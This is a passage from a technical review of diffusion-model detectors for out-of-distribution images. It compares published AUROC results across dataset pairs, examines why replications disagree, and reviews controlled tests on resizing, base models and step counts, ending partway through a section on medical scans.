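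Looking inside the network can reveal a response that its later layers hide. In the two-sheet model, suppose one layer holds the probability that the input came from the upper sheet. The output multiplies this probability by the distance between the sheets. In an example from Javid and colleagues, the sheets are 0.5 apart and a response must exceed 0.020 to rank among the top three. The response across the sheets reaches 0.031 in the inner layer but only 0.008 in the output, so the output's top three don't reflect the uncertainty about which sheet the input came from. In trained networks with SVHN as outliers, they found that sensitivity on outliers rose at inner layers but barely changed or fell at the output. The two-sheet theorem concerns the posterior covariance, which belongs to the output. The finding that inner layers respond to the same kind of uncertainty comes from particular trained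 networks and does not follow from the theorem.

DUO chooses a layer without outliers by using rotated and vertically flipped inlier images as substitutes. It picks the layer whose sensitivity best separates these images from the originals, then keeps the three noise levels at which that sensitivity varies least, relative to its mean, among untransformed inliers. GEPC uses several of the same transformations but relies on the opposite assumption, that a model of the inliers will treat a rotated image like the original. Which assumption is better depends on whether rotation makes an image abnormal, as it does for a face but not for a patch of open sea.

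DUO finally standardises the denoising error and the sensitivity, so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on inliers, and combines them as

$$S=w\,z_{\text{error}}+(1-w)\,z_{\text{sens}},\qquad 0\le w\le1 .$$

Let $\Delta_{\text{error}}$ now stand for the outliers' mean standardised error, $\Delta_{\text{sens}}$ for their mean standardised sensitivity, and $\rho$ for the correlation between the two scores on inliers. The outliers' mean combined score, in units of the inliers' standard deviation, is

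$$\mathrm{gap}(w)=\frac{w\,\Delta_{\text{error}}+(1-w)\,\Delta_{\text{sens}}}{\sqrt{w^2+(1-w)^2+2w(1-w)\rho}} .$$

The numerator averages the two shifts. The denominator is the spread of the combined score among inliers, which is smaller than 1 when the scores fluctuate independently or in opposite directions.

Suppose the sensitivity shifts by 1 on outliers, the scores are uncorrelated on inliers, and $w=0.5$. If the error also shifts by 1, the combined score's gap is $1/\sqrt{0.5}\approx1.41$, compared with 1 for sensitivity alone. With normally distributed scores of equal spread, the AUROC rises from 0.76 to 0.84. If the error shifts by −1, because the outliers are easier to denoise, the two shifts cancel and the AUROC drops to 0.50.

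The best weight depends on the shifts, which are unknown without outliers, so DUO again estimates them from rotated and flipped inliers. On CIFAR-100, the transformed images had slightly higher denoising errors than the originals, and DUO gave the error a weight of 0.32. But SVHN's errors were much lower than the inliers', and the combined AUROC was 0.839, compared with 0.899 for sensitivity alone.

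## Benchmark comparisons on pairs of image datasets

DUO's AUROC of 0.839 on CIFAR-100 vs SVHN comes from a table of twelve dataset pairs. Most of the evidence for this family of detectors comes from tables like this one. Researchers rank the detectors by their average AUROC across all pairs and usually also report the number of function evaluations per image.

Papers use different pairs. Heng and colleagues used CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA as inliers and tested each against the other two as well as CIFAR-100 and Textures (photographs of surfaces and materials), which gives twelve pairs. Shoushtari and colleagues left out Textures and also used CIFAR-100 as an inlier set, which again gives twelve pairs, nine of them the same.

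Three older detectors recur as baselines. DDPM-OOD adds noise to an input, reconstructs it with a diffusion model, and measures how different the reconstruction looks from the input. LMD (Lift, Map, Detect) masks part of the image and uses a diffusion model to fill it in. Density of States fits density estimates to several statistics of a likelihood model, much as DiffPath does with its path statistics.

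### The original results

Heng and colleagues published these averages over their twelve pairs in 2024:

| Detector | Base model | Average AUROC | Function evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSMA | One per inlier set | 0.945 | 10 |
| DiffPath-6D | CelebA | 0.931 | 10 |
| LMD | One per inlier set | 0.865 | 10,000 |
| DiffPath-6D | ImageNet | 0.850 | 10 |
| DDPM-OOD | One per inlier set | 0.746 | 350 |
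| Likelihood | One per inlier set | 0.689 | 1,000 |

A single CelebA model drew attention by coming within 0.014 of MSMA's separate networks, but it was the best of the four base models that Heng and colleagues tried on these pairs. The other three averaged between 0.838 and 0.853.

Heng and colleagues also write that DiffPath beat every baseline except MSMA, but the averages they compare cover different pairs of datasets. Density of States averages 0.928 in their table, with no results for Textures, where DiffPath is nearly perfect. On the nine pairs that both detectors cover, DiffPath averages 0.918, slightly below Density of States.

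Barkley and colleagues compared SCOPED with DiffPath on nine dataset pairs, using the same base model, and report averages of 0.892 for SCOPED and 0.918 for DiffPath. The DiffPath figure equals the average of its published results, so it probably comes from the earlier paper rather than a new run. SCOPED is slightly less accurate but faster, needing the equivalent of about four function evaluations compared with DiffPath's ten.

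### The later, lower results

In 2026, Javid and colleagues published a larger comparison on the second set of twelve pairs. The middle column below shows averages over only the nine pairs that Heng and colleagues also used.

| Detector | All 12 pairs | Nine shared pairs | Lowest single pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUO | 0.897 | 0.969 | 0.544 |
| EigenScore | 0.838 | 0.925 | 0.427 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.817 | 0.886 | 0.462 |
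| DiffPathV2 | 0.810 | 0.889 | 0.483 |
| DiffPath | 0.784 | 0.813 | 0.328 |
| GEPC | 0.784 | 0.856 | 0.427 |
| LMD | 0.771 | 0.816 | 0.569 |
| SCOPED | 0.756 | 0.803 | 0.446 |
| Density of States | 0.693 | 0.726 | 0.456 |

Eight of the baseline rows in this table, including DiffPath's, match the 2025 table of Shoushtari and colleagues in every digit, so Javid and colleagues appear to have reused them. The two papers also share an author. The 2026 comparison therefore does not independently confirm that DiffPath does worse than first reported. The rows for DUO, GEPC, SCOPED, DiffPathV2 and the fixed-settings version of EigenScore are new.

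DiffPath's average falls from 0.931 in the original paper to 0.784 here, a drop of 0.147. Nearly half of this (0.068) comes from the change of pairs, because the easy Textures pairs gave way to harder ones with CIFAR-100 as inliers. The other 0.079 comes from lower results on the nine shared pairs:

| Pair | DiffPath, 2024 | DiffPath, 2025 | Likelihood, 2024 | Likelihood, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
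| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.910 | 0.729 | 0.091 | 0.545 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.897 | 0.885 | 0.574 | 0.599 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 0.590 | 0.554 | 0.521 | 0.558 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.939 | 0.919 | 0.990 | 0.635 |
| SVHN vs CelebA | 0.979 | 0.328 | 0.999 | 0.636 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-100 | 0.953 | 0.941 | 0.992 | 0.660 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.814 | 0.507 |
| CelebA vs SVHN | 1.000 | 0.964 | 0.105 | 0.753 |
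| CelebA vs CIFAR-100 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.786 | 0.671 |
| Average | 0.918 | 0.813 | 0.652 | 0.618 |

DiffPath's results mostly held up, except for a collapse on SVHN vs CelebA and a substantial drop on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN. These two account for 69% and 19% of its total drop in performance on these pairs. No other pair's score changed by more than 0.036.

The likelihood baseline's results changed far more, although its average barely changed. The 2024 results show the familiar reversal when SVHN supplies the outliers and near-perfect detection when it supplies the inliers, but the 2025 results show neither. Since the reversal is well documented, the 2025 likelihoods need explaining.

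Other baselines moved too, and not all in the same direction. On the nine shared pairs, the averages were:

| Detector | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Density of States | 0.928 | 0.726 |
| DiffPath | 0.918 | 0.813 |
| LMD | 0.868 | 0.816 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.742 | 0.886 |

The order of the four is exactly reversed. DDPM-OOD went from 0.390 to 0.944 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, a larger change than most of the differences between methods that these papers measure. Something in the set-up must strongly affect the results, and not only those for DiffPath.

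### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Heng and colleagues trained their own CelebA base model with a cosine noise schedule of 4,000 steps. The later DiffPath runs used a CelebA model trained with EDM, a diffusion framework whose networks receive the noise level itself instead of a step number. DiffPath's sums depend on which noise levels the path includes, so a different schedule would change them even if both networks were equally good.

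This explanation of the 0.328 is a guess. Heng and colleagues varied the number of steps from 5 to 50 and the base model across four datasets, and the six-number version always scored at least 0.940 on SVHN vs CelebA. Even an untrained network scored 0.592. Javid and colleagues refer readers to a figure in the conference version of the EigenScore paper for an analysis of DiffPath with the EDM model.

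Another possible explanation is the statistical scorer. Shoushtari and colleagues used the official DiffPath code but do not report the settings of its Gaussian mixture or how many images they fitted it to. If they used only 500 images, a mixture with 50 components and full covariances would have 1,399 free parameters to estimate from 3,000 numbers, and could easily give unreliable densities. This is also a guess. They probably did not switch to the one-number version, DiffPath-1D, by accident, since it scored only 0.666 on CelebA vs SVHN in the original paper, while the later runs scored 0.964.

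Resizing cannot explain the drop on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, because both datasets already have the models' 32×32 resolution. Resizing could affect results on CelebA, whose photographs are larger, but then the result for CIFAR-10 vs CelebA should probably have changed by more than 0.012.

The later papers tested each pair on 500 inliers and 500 outliers, for which the standard error of an AUROC is at most about 0.02. Chance therefore can't explain the large changes, such as the one from 0.979 to 0.328, but differences of 0.01 between detectors are too small to be meaningful.

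For the likelihood baseline, both groups say they used OpenAI's public improved-diffusion repository. Heng and colleagues ran it on the CIFAR-10 model released with that code and on an SVHN model trained with the same settings. Shoushtari and colleagues trained their diffusion models with EDM. If they ran the improved-diffusion code on those models, they do not explain how they connected it to a kind of model it was not written for. A mismatch between the code and the models could produce likelihoods that contain little information.

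The input-complexity baseline shows a second oddity that suggests the same thing. This baseline subtracts the compressed size of an image from its negative log-likelihood. In the 2024 results, the correction lowers the AUROC for SVHN vs CIFAR-10 from 0.990 to 0.080. In the 2025 results, it never changes an AUROC by more than 0.020, as if the subtracted term were negligible. Mismatched units would have this effect, but the paper doesn't give enough information to tell whether they are the cause.

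### Tuning on outliers

Barkley and colleagues object to the original DiffPath results on different grounds, writing that methods such as DiffPath "sweep hyperparameters on OOD benchmarks", whereas SCOPED chooses its noise levels using inliers alone. If so, DiffPath's published figures would depend partly on tuning with outlier data.

Heng and colleagues neither confirm nor rule this out, since they give no criterion for their choice of mixture. They also compared step counts and base models on the test pairs, and they present ten steps and the CelebA model as the best choices. The base model matters more than the step count, which has only a small effect; even five steps averaged 0.929. SCOPED shares the problem to some extent, because it also uses the CelebA base model and Barkley and colleagues defend its sign factor partly by its effect in the image tests.

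Shoushtari and colleagues used outlier images to choose EigenScore's settings for each pair and obtained an average of 0.867 (the paper prints 0.869). With one fixed setting for all pairs, the average was 0.834, close to the 0.838 that Javid and colleagues report. Nearly two thirds of the gain from tuning came from a single pair, CIFAR-100 vs CelebA, where the score rose from 0.448 to 0.700.

Javid and colleagues ran a similar experiment on DUO. They chose its network layer and noise levels using images from one outlier dataset, which was CelebA except when CelebA was the inlier set. The average rose from 0.897 to 0.920. All of the net gain came from the pairs where CelebA was also the test outlier, and the average did not improve on the eight pairs whose outliers were not used for tuning.

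These gains of 0.02 to 0.03 are small compared with DiffPath's drop of 0.105 on the nine shared pairs. SCOPED's figure also fell, from 0.892 in its own paper to 0.803 in the 2026 table, although its noise levels were not tuned on outliers. Tuning is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the lower figures, though the criticism of it may be fair.

### What an average over pairs can show

The average AUROC over the twelve dataset pairs is the probability that the detector correctly ranks a random inlier and a random outlier from a randomly chosen pair. This is a reasonable summary for someone who expects outliers to be about as varied as these datasets. It is of little help in predicting how well a detector will do in any particular use, because detectors with the same average can fail on different pairs.

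DiffPath and GEPC both average 0.784 in the 2026 table. On SVHN vs CelebA, DiffPath scores 0.328 and GEPC 0.865, while on CIFAR-100 vs CelebA, DiffPath scores 0.887 and GEPC 0.563. Someone whose inliers resembled one of these sets would therefore have a clear preference despite the equal averages. LMD ranks seventh of the nine detectors in the table by average, but its lowest score, 0.569, is better than any other detector's lowest.

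A single pair can also change the ranking. Without SVHN vs CelebA, DiffPath averages 0.825 and EigenScore 0.824, so the detector in joint fifth place would be almost level with the one in second. DUO would still lead, with 0.888. Its lead also depends little on its settings, since its average stayed between 0.892 and 0.901 when the number of random directions, noise draws or singular values changed.

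Of DUO's two components, denoising error alone does better than sensitivity alone on seven of the twelve pairs, but its average is lower, at 0.704 against 0.856. The low average comes mainly from the three pairs with SVHN as outliers, where denoising error scores 0.558, 0.148 and 0.122.

The twelve pairs also provide much less evidence than twelve independent pairs would, because they reuse four datasets, two of which, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, look almost alike. For all 13 detectors that Javid and colleagues list, the results on SVHN vs CIFAR-10 and SVHN vs CIFAR-100 differ by at most 0.031, so the average in effect counts the same comparison twice.

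The comparison also mixes detectors whose base model is trained on the inliers (DUO and EigenScore) with detectors that use a single CelebA model for every pair (DiffPath and DiffPathV2). DUO's higher average may therefore reflect its base model as well as its score. MSMA, which also trains on the inliers and led the 2024 table, is missing from the later tables. Its published average on the nine shared pairs is 0.928, close to EigenScore's 0.925, but the two figures come from different set-ups.

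Rankings change again with other image sets. Javid and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as inliers against Textures and two sets of scene photographs, LSUN and iSUN. DUO averaged 0.893, EigenScore 0.848, DiffPath 0.758 and GEPC 0.677. Their DiffPath score for CIFAR-10 vs Textures is again lower than in the original DiffPath paper, at 0.780 instead of 0.923.

With 64×64 ImageNet photographs as inliers and SVHN as outliers, DUO scored 0.952 and DDPM-OOD scored 0.208, compared with DDPM-OOD's 0.944 when CIFAR-10 was the inlier set. On 256×256 images, with human faces as inliers and animal faces as outliers, DUO scored 0.999 and GEPC 0.818. DiffPath (0.593) and EigenScore (0.532) were not far above chance, although EigenScore had ranked second on small images.

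### Near-OOD pairs

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 differ in which objects they show and in little else, so they test whether a detector responds to content. Most do not:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.880 | 0.642 |
| DUO | 0.876 | 0.657 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.618 | 0.462 |
| LMD | 0.601 | 0.569 |
| GEPC | 0.582 | 0.427 |
| DiffPath | 0.554 | 0.475 |
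| SCOPED | 0.553 | 0.446 |
| DiffPathV2 | 0.535 | 0.483 |

These figures all come from Javid and colleagues. The two studies agree here about DiffPath, which originally scored 0.590 in the first column. MSMA scored 0.615 in the 2024 table even though it was trained on the inliers, so a suitable base model is not enough. DiffPathV2 scored 0.535, which adds to the doubts about the 0.994 that Abdi and colleagues reported for it on the same pair.

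EigenScore and DUO outperform the other scores in the first column, and the gap of 0.004 between them is well within sampling error. Both measure how strongly the network reacts to small changes in a noised input, which suggests that this reaction carries information about content that the other scores miss. Their advantage shrinks when the inliers come from CIFAR-100. This may be because its hundred classes cover a wider range of images, so photographs from CIFAR-10 differ less from the inliers, but neither paper tests this.

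On the other common near-OOD test, which uses TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) as the outliers, DiffPath scores 0.993 for CIFAR-10 and 0.995 for CIFAR-100, well above DUO's 0.952 and 0.855. These near-perfect scores are strange for a detector that could barely tell one set of object photographs from another on the previous test.

The likely cause is image preparation. TinyImageNet pictures are 64×64 pixels, so Shoushtari and colleagues had to shrink them to 32×32, while the CIFAR images kept their original size. DiffPath may be detecting traces of the shrinking. Heng and colleagues, who put both datasets through the same resizing, report an average of 0.607 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Given their 0.580 for CIFAR-100, this implies only about 0.63 for TinyImageNet. They also used a different base model (ImageNet instead of CelebA), so the comparison does not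 prove that shrinking is the cause.

Classifiers train on labelled inliers, so they learn the differences between classes directly. In the same test, Heng and colleagues quote 0.907 for a method that measures the distance to the nearest inliers in a classifier's features. DUO uses no labels, and averaging its results for the same two outlier sets gives 0.914. That would be notable for an unsupervised detector, although resizing may again have contributed to the TinyImageNet result. With TinyImageNet as inliers and two harder sets of ImageNet-like photographs as outliers, DiffPath scored 0.845, above the 0.818 of the best of four classifier-based methods.

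### Running costs

Javid and colleagues timed six detectors on one Nvidia A100 graphics card, with one image at a time:

| Detector | Function evaluations | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| GEPC | 16 | 0.15 |
| DUO | 197 | 0.28 |
| DiffPath | 10 | 0.29 |
| DDPM-OOD | 350 | 3.62 |
| EigenScore | 7,000 | 9.48 |
| LMD | 10,000 | 190.85 |

DUO takes about as long as DiffPath to score a single image, even though it makes almost twenty times as many function evaluations. DiffPath has to run its steps one after another, which leaves most of the graphics card idle when there is only one image, while DUO runs its evaluations in parallel. The two are therefore about equally fast for a robot or camera that has to check each input as it arrives.

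A full batch of images keeps the GPU busy with either method, so the time per image depends on the total number of evaluations. At the speed Heng and colleagues measured for batches, DUO would take roughly 190 milliseconds per image, compared with 10 for DiffPath. SCOPED, which is not in the timing table, would take about 4 milliseconds if computing its derivative takes as long as an ordinary evaluation.

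These figures exclude training. DUO and EigenScore need a new diffusion model for each new inlier set, but DiffPath does not, and training one can take far more compute than running the detector. For a user whose definition of normal changes often, avoiding this training may matter more than the difference in average AUROC.

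## Controlled tests of what drives the scores

A high AUROC shows that a detector can separate two datasets, but not which difference between them it used. CIFAR-10 and CelebA differ in content, texture, sharpness and file processing. Experiments that change one factor at a time give better evidence of which one the detector used. Most such experiments on path statistics come from Heng and colleagues, who varied the resizing method, the base model's training data and the number of steps along the path.

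### Resizing

The ImageNet base model accepts only 64×64-pixel images. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN images are 32×32 and must be enlarged, while CelebA and Textures images are larger than 64×64 and must be shrunk. Enlarging blurs an image because interpolation fills in the new pixels with mixtures of their neighbours, but shrinking doesn't blur it. Simply resizing every image to 64×64 therefore leaves the CIFAR-10 photographs blurrier than the CelebA faces.

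Heng and colleagues match the blur by shrinking the larger images to the resolution of the smaller ones, then enlarging both sets to 64×64. The table compares the two procedures for the six-number version of DiffPath.

| Pair | Direct resizing | Matched resizing |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.999 | 0.502 |
| CIFAR-10 vs Textures | 0.999 | 0.841 |
| SVHN vs CelebA | 1.000 | 0.964 |
| SVHN vs Textures | 1.000 | 0.969 |
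| CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.807 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-100 | 0.998 | 0.843 |
| CelebA vs SVHN | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| CelebA vs Textures | 0.981 | 0.964 |
| Average of all 12 pairs | 0.942 | 0.850 |

The four pairs not shown each compare two datasets of 32×32-pixel images, and their results do not change. CIFAR-10 vs CelebA accounts for 45% of the total drop.

A difference in blur is evidently enough for DiffPath to separate two datasets almost perfectly. When the blur is matched, a detector fitted to CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles cannot tell them from human faces at all. Fitting the detector to the faces instead gives 0.807, probably because faces resemble one another more than CIFAR-10 photographs do. A density fitted to the narrow range of the faces' statistics excludes many of the photographs, but one fitted to the photographs' wider range can include most faces.

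The result fits the earlier Gaussian calculation, in which path statistics depend mainly on fine detail. A 64×64 image has four times as many spatial frequencies as a 32×32 image, so enlarging a 32×32 image to that size leaves about three quarters of the frequencies with almost no signal. The calculation also implies that noise predictions should be smaller for the enlarged images, but Heng and colleagues do not report which set of images had larger noise predictions.

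DiffPath still scores 0.964 on SVHN vs CelebA with matched resizing, so the test does not show that it detects only blur. Matching also does not remove every trace of image processing. The CIFAR photographs are shrunken versions of larger pictures, and differences in shrinking method or file compression may remain.

### The base model's training data

Heng and colleagues also ran the detector with base models trained on four different datasets, and with a network that had random weights. Splitting their twelve pairs by whether CelebA takes part shows where the best model gets its advantage:

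| Base model trained on | Six pairs with CelebA | Six pairs without CelebA | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.818 | 0.888 | 0.853 |
| SVHN | 0.814 | 0.861 | 0.838 |
| CelebA | 0.979 | 0.883 | 0.931 |
| ImageNet | 0.844 | 0.857 | 0.850 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.501 |

The CelebA model leads only on pairs that include faces. On the others, the CIFAR-10 model is slightly ahead.

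Heng and colleagues conclude that DiffPath benefits when the base model has seen the inliers, but does not require it. Some results support this. With SVHN as inliers, the SVHN model averages 0.99 and the other three trained models average 0.96 or 0.97. On CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, however, the CIFAR-10 model scores only 0.484 despite having seen the inliers, and the SVHN and ImageNet models score 0.482 and 0.502. Only the CelebA model, which has seen the outliers, separates the two datasets, with a score of 0.897. A user who does not know what the outliers will be cannot deliberately choose a model trained on them. The CIFAR-10 and SVHN models also work at 32×32 pixels, so enlargement cannot explain their failure.

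A later experiment suggests that the effect of the training data depends on the network as well. Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots*, compared detectors on the same twelve pairs while holding the base model and image preparation fixed. They also matched the noise levels by signal-to-noise ratio, because step 100 in one diffusion framework can mean a different amount of noise from step 100 in another. They used two kinds of network, improved-diffusion and EDM, and trained each on CIFAR-10 or CelebA:

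| Detector | Network | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPath | improved-diffusion | 0.778 | 0.829 |
| DiffPath | EDM | 0.792 | 0.776 |
| MSMA | improved-diffusion | 0.792 | 0.881 |
| MSMA | EDM | 0.796 | 0.790 |

Training on CelebA helps both detectors when they use improved-diffusion but slightly hurts both when they use EDM. Training on faces therefore does not always give the advantage that Heng and colleagues found for CelebA.

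DiffPath's best average in the tests by Rouzoumka and colleagues is 0.829, about 0.10 below the original 0.931. This evidence is separate from the lower figures that Shoushtari and colleagues published. It is not a clean replication, though, because Rouzoumka and colleagues adapted DiffPath to their common framework and did not tune it for each network. They also propose a competing detector.

### An untrained network

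The untrained network's statistics do differ between datasets. Its results on the twelve individual pairs range from 0.31 to 0.693, whereas random guessing would give about 0.5 on every pair. Heng and colleagues treat its average of 0.501 as random guessing, but the average is close to 0.5 because six of the results are below 0.5, and the detector ranks the outliers as more normal about as often as it ranks them as more abnormal.

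The detector can rank outliers as more normal even though it fits a density to the inliers. Suppose a statistic has mean 0 for both groups, with a standard deviation of 1 for inliers and 0.5 for outliers. The outliers crowd around the inliers' most common value, so they get high densities. With normal distributions the AUROC is

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\sigma_{\text{out}}}{\sigma_{\text{in}}}=\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan 0.5\approx0.295 .$$

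Swapping the groups gives 0.705. The two values add up to 1 because both densities rank inputs by their distance from 0, whichever group supplied the inliers.

The untrained network's results have the same pattern:

| Datasets | First as inliers | Second as inliers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.338 | 0.665 | 1.003 |
| CIFAR-10 and CelebA | 0.426 | 0.577 | 1.003 |
| SVHN and CelebA | 0.592 | 0.411 | 1.003 |

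The detector seems to put the images in nearly the same order whichever dataset it was fitted to. A simple property such as contrast could produce this order, although Heng and colleagues do not investigate this. But with the trained CelebA model, CIFAR-10 and SVHN score 0.910 and 0.939, so the detector works whichever of the two it is fitted to. Training separates the datasets' statistics enough for the fitted density to be useful.

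### The number of steps

If the curvature of the path is what reveals outliers, then computing it more accurately should improve detection. With five steps across 4,000 noise levels, each estimated "derivative" compares predictions about 800 levels apart. Heng and colleagues compared four step counts, using the CelebA model and the six-number statistic:

| Steps | Average of 12 pairs | CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | SVHN vs CelebA |
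|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.929 | 0.928 | 0.955 | 0.940 |
| 10 | 0.931 | 0.897 | 0.939 | 0.979 |
| 25 | 0.919 | 0.866 | 0.882 | 0.997 |
| 50 | 0.910 | 0.831 | 0.853 | 0.996 |

A more accurate derivative does not improve results on average, and it lowers them by about 0.10 on two of these pairs. Heng and colleagues suggest that combining several statistics makes the quality of the derivative less important. They did not repeat the test with DiffPath-1D, which would have been a more direct check because it relies on curvature alone.

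The experiment weakens the curvature interpretation but doesn't refute it. Changing the number of steps also changes which noise levels enter the sums and how far apart the compared predictions are. A cleaner test would follow the path in fifty steps but compute the statistics from the same ten noise levels as before. A more accurate solver also follows the network's equation more closely, including the network's errors on unfamiliar images, so its path isn't necessarily closer to the one a perfect model would give.

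The comparison with MSMA, which does not move the input, casts doubt on whether following the path helps. In the table from Rouzoumka and colleagues, MSMA beats DiffPath in all four settings, by 0.004 to 0.052, with the same ten function evaluations. MSMA also keeps its noise levels separate, which may offset some benefit of following the path, but no such benefit is visible in these results.

Rouzoumka and colleagues' detector, CFS (Canonical Feature Snapshots), needs only one network evaluation. It adds a little noise to the image and reads a layer's activations. It records the mean and standard deviation of each feature map over all positions, then measures how far these numbers are from the inliers' averages. With a base model trained on CIFAR-10, the version that reads a single layer near the output averages 0.886 with improved-diffusion and 0.919 with EDM, both over 0.10 higher than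 DiffPath.

The base models therefore contain useful information that DiffPath's six numbers leave out. Part of the gain may come from keeping many more numbers. CFS discards the positions of features, so it succeeds without information about how objects are arranged in the image.

### Larger or smaller noise predictions

Shoushtari and colleagues found that SVHN has smaller path statistics than CIFAR-10. They also plotted these statistics for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the two datasets' values overlapped heavily. They argue that no rule of the form "larger is more abnormal" is reliable.

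This kind of reversal is unavoidable with a single base model. The statistics depend only on the image and the model, so if SVHN has smaller values than CIFAR-10 when CIFAR-10 supplies the inliers, it still does when the roles are swapped. A threshold in one direction would therefore fail on one of the two tasks. DiffPath as designed avoids this problem because it uses a fitted density.

The direction of the difference is still evidence about what the statistics measure. If they measured distance from the inliers, SVHN should have larger values than CIFAR-10. Its values are smaller, as one would expect if the statistics measured the amount of detail in an image, since SVHN images have little.

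### Image complexity and frequency content

The DiffPath-1D results give more evidence for that interpretation. With the ImageNet model, DiffPath-1D averages 0.972 on the six pairs that include SVHN and 0.640 on the six that do not. The six-number version has a smaller gap, 0.945 against 0.756. With the CelebA model, the gap for DiffPath-1D is much smaller, 0.854 against 0.789. SVHN is simpler than the other datasets but also depicts different things, and either difference could explain these gaps.

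No published experiment appears to test path statistics directly against image complexity or frequency content. Serrà et al. and Karczewski et al. ran such tests for likelihood by simplifying or blurring images step by step. The closest equivalent for diffusion detectors is the decomposition by Javid et al., but it concerns denoising error rather than path statistics. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses measures of texture and frequency content, but as extra inputs to a detector rather than to explain an existing one.

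The missing tests would be easy to run. One is to select CIFAR-10 and SVHN images with equal compressed file sizes and check whether DiffPath still scores about 0.910 on that pair. Another is to blur a set of inliers in stages and record the path statistics at each stage, which would also show whether noise predictions get smaller as detail decreases.

A third test could scramble photographs using the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Shifting the waves at random without changing their strengths makes the objects unrecognizable but preserves the amount of detail at each scale. To separate photographs from their scrambled versions, DiffPath would have to be using some further structure, such as edges. If it could not separate them, it would probably be responding only to the amount of detail at each scale.

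### Whether the detectors answer the right question

Li and colleagues object more generally that OOD detectors do not measure what their users want to know. They mainly target detectors built on classifiers. Some of these flag an input if the classifier's internal features for it are far from those of the training data, and others if the classifier's label prediction is uncertain. Neither large feature distance nor an uncertain label implies that the input comes from another distribution. In one test, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and used feature distance to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, because the features that separate cats from vehicles are nearly the same for dogs as for cats. An ordinary inlier photograph that contains several objects can also make the label prediction uncertain.

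These failures come from training on class labels, so they do not affect unsupervised generative detectors. Li and colleagues object to such detectors because the best ranking depends on the ratio of outlier to inlier density, and a model of the inliers estimates only the inlier density. In one experiment, they modelled a classifier's features with a Gaussian mixture and found that detection improved steadily as they worsened the mixture's fit to the inliers.

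Li and colleagues also tested a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, using its training loss as the detection score. The score did fairly well against iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, but failed badly against Textures. The model could often reconstruct noised textures accurately despite never having trained on them. The researchers did not test path statistics, which may not fail in the same way.

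The argument about density does apply to DiffPath, because it also models only the inliers. Its ranking can depend on which form of the statistic it uses, just as likelihood depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose the inliers' density is 0.10 at $s=1$ and 0.12 at $s=4$, so the detector treats the second value as more normal. If it used $s^2$ instead, each density would be divided by $2s$, giving 0.05 and 0.015, and the detector would treat the first value as more normal.

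Li and colleagues argue that replacing density with typicality does not avoid the problem, because someone must still choose which property should be typical. For a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the point with every coordinate equal to 1 is exactly the expected distance from the centre, so it is typical by that measure. But its coordinates average 1, which is highly atypical because the average for a sample from this Gaussian is almost always within 0.05 of 0.

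Any summary of an input has such blind spots. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* extends an earlier proof that, if a single statistic gives many different inputs the same value, some other input distribution produces the same distribution of values as the inliers. Making some inputs more common and others with the same value rarer can produce such a distribution. The statistic's distribution stays the same, so no test based on it can detect the change. The paper uses several statistics to reduce the blind spots, but the same construction works for six numbers, or for any set that does not identify the input completely.

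Defenders of path statistics can cite Li and colleagues' own appendix, which argues that OOD detection needs a coarse description of the input, one that keeps the differences a user cares about and drops the rest. If the inliers are a thousand breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat, a detailed density would rate each dog about a hundred times less likely than each cat. That difference is useless to someone who wants to detect other animals and only needs the categories "dog" and "cat". Path statistics are one such coarse description. The missing half of the ratio is also no reason to prefer another unsupervised detector, since none has access to the outliers.

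Under this reply, experiments decide which description to use, so the controlled tests matter more than the theory. A user who wants to catch blurred or badly resized images has good reason to use path statistics. However, their score of 0.502 on photographs against faces suggests that they may miss outliers that are new kinds of object.

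## Tests outside the standard image benchmarks

Medical scans, recorded motion and factory photographs have different kinds of detail from small web photographs, so testing on them shows whether path statistics work on other data. Most of these tests also change the base model, the scorer or the way the detector adds noise, which makes it harder to tell what caused a good or bad result.

### Medical scans

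*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* tests its detector on six datasets, with images resized to 128×128 pixels. In the near-OOD test, the outliers come from classes left out of the inlier dataset, such as diseased patients when the inliers are healthy. In the far-OOD test, they come from the other five datasets, most of which use a different imaging method. The main version of the detector uses one base model, trained on colon tissue, for the colour datasets and another, trained on kidney tissue, for the greyscale ones. Only the density estimate is specific to each set of inliers.

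| Inliers | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 0.896 | 0.956 |
| Skin lesions | 0.773 | 0.991 |
| Colon tissue | 0.921 | 0.966 |
| Kidney tissue | 0.646 | 0.999 |
| Chest X-rays (pneumonia) | 0.868 | 1.000 |
| Chest X-rays (COVID-19) | 0.893 | 0.707 |
| Average | 0.833 | 0.937 |

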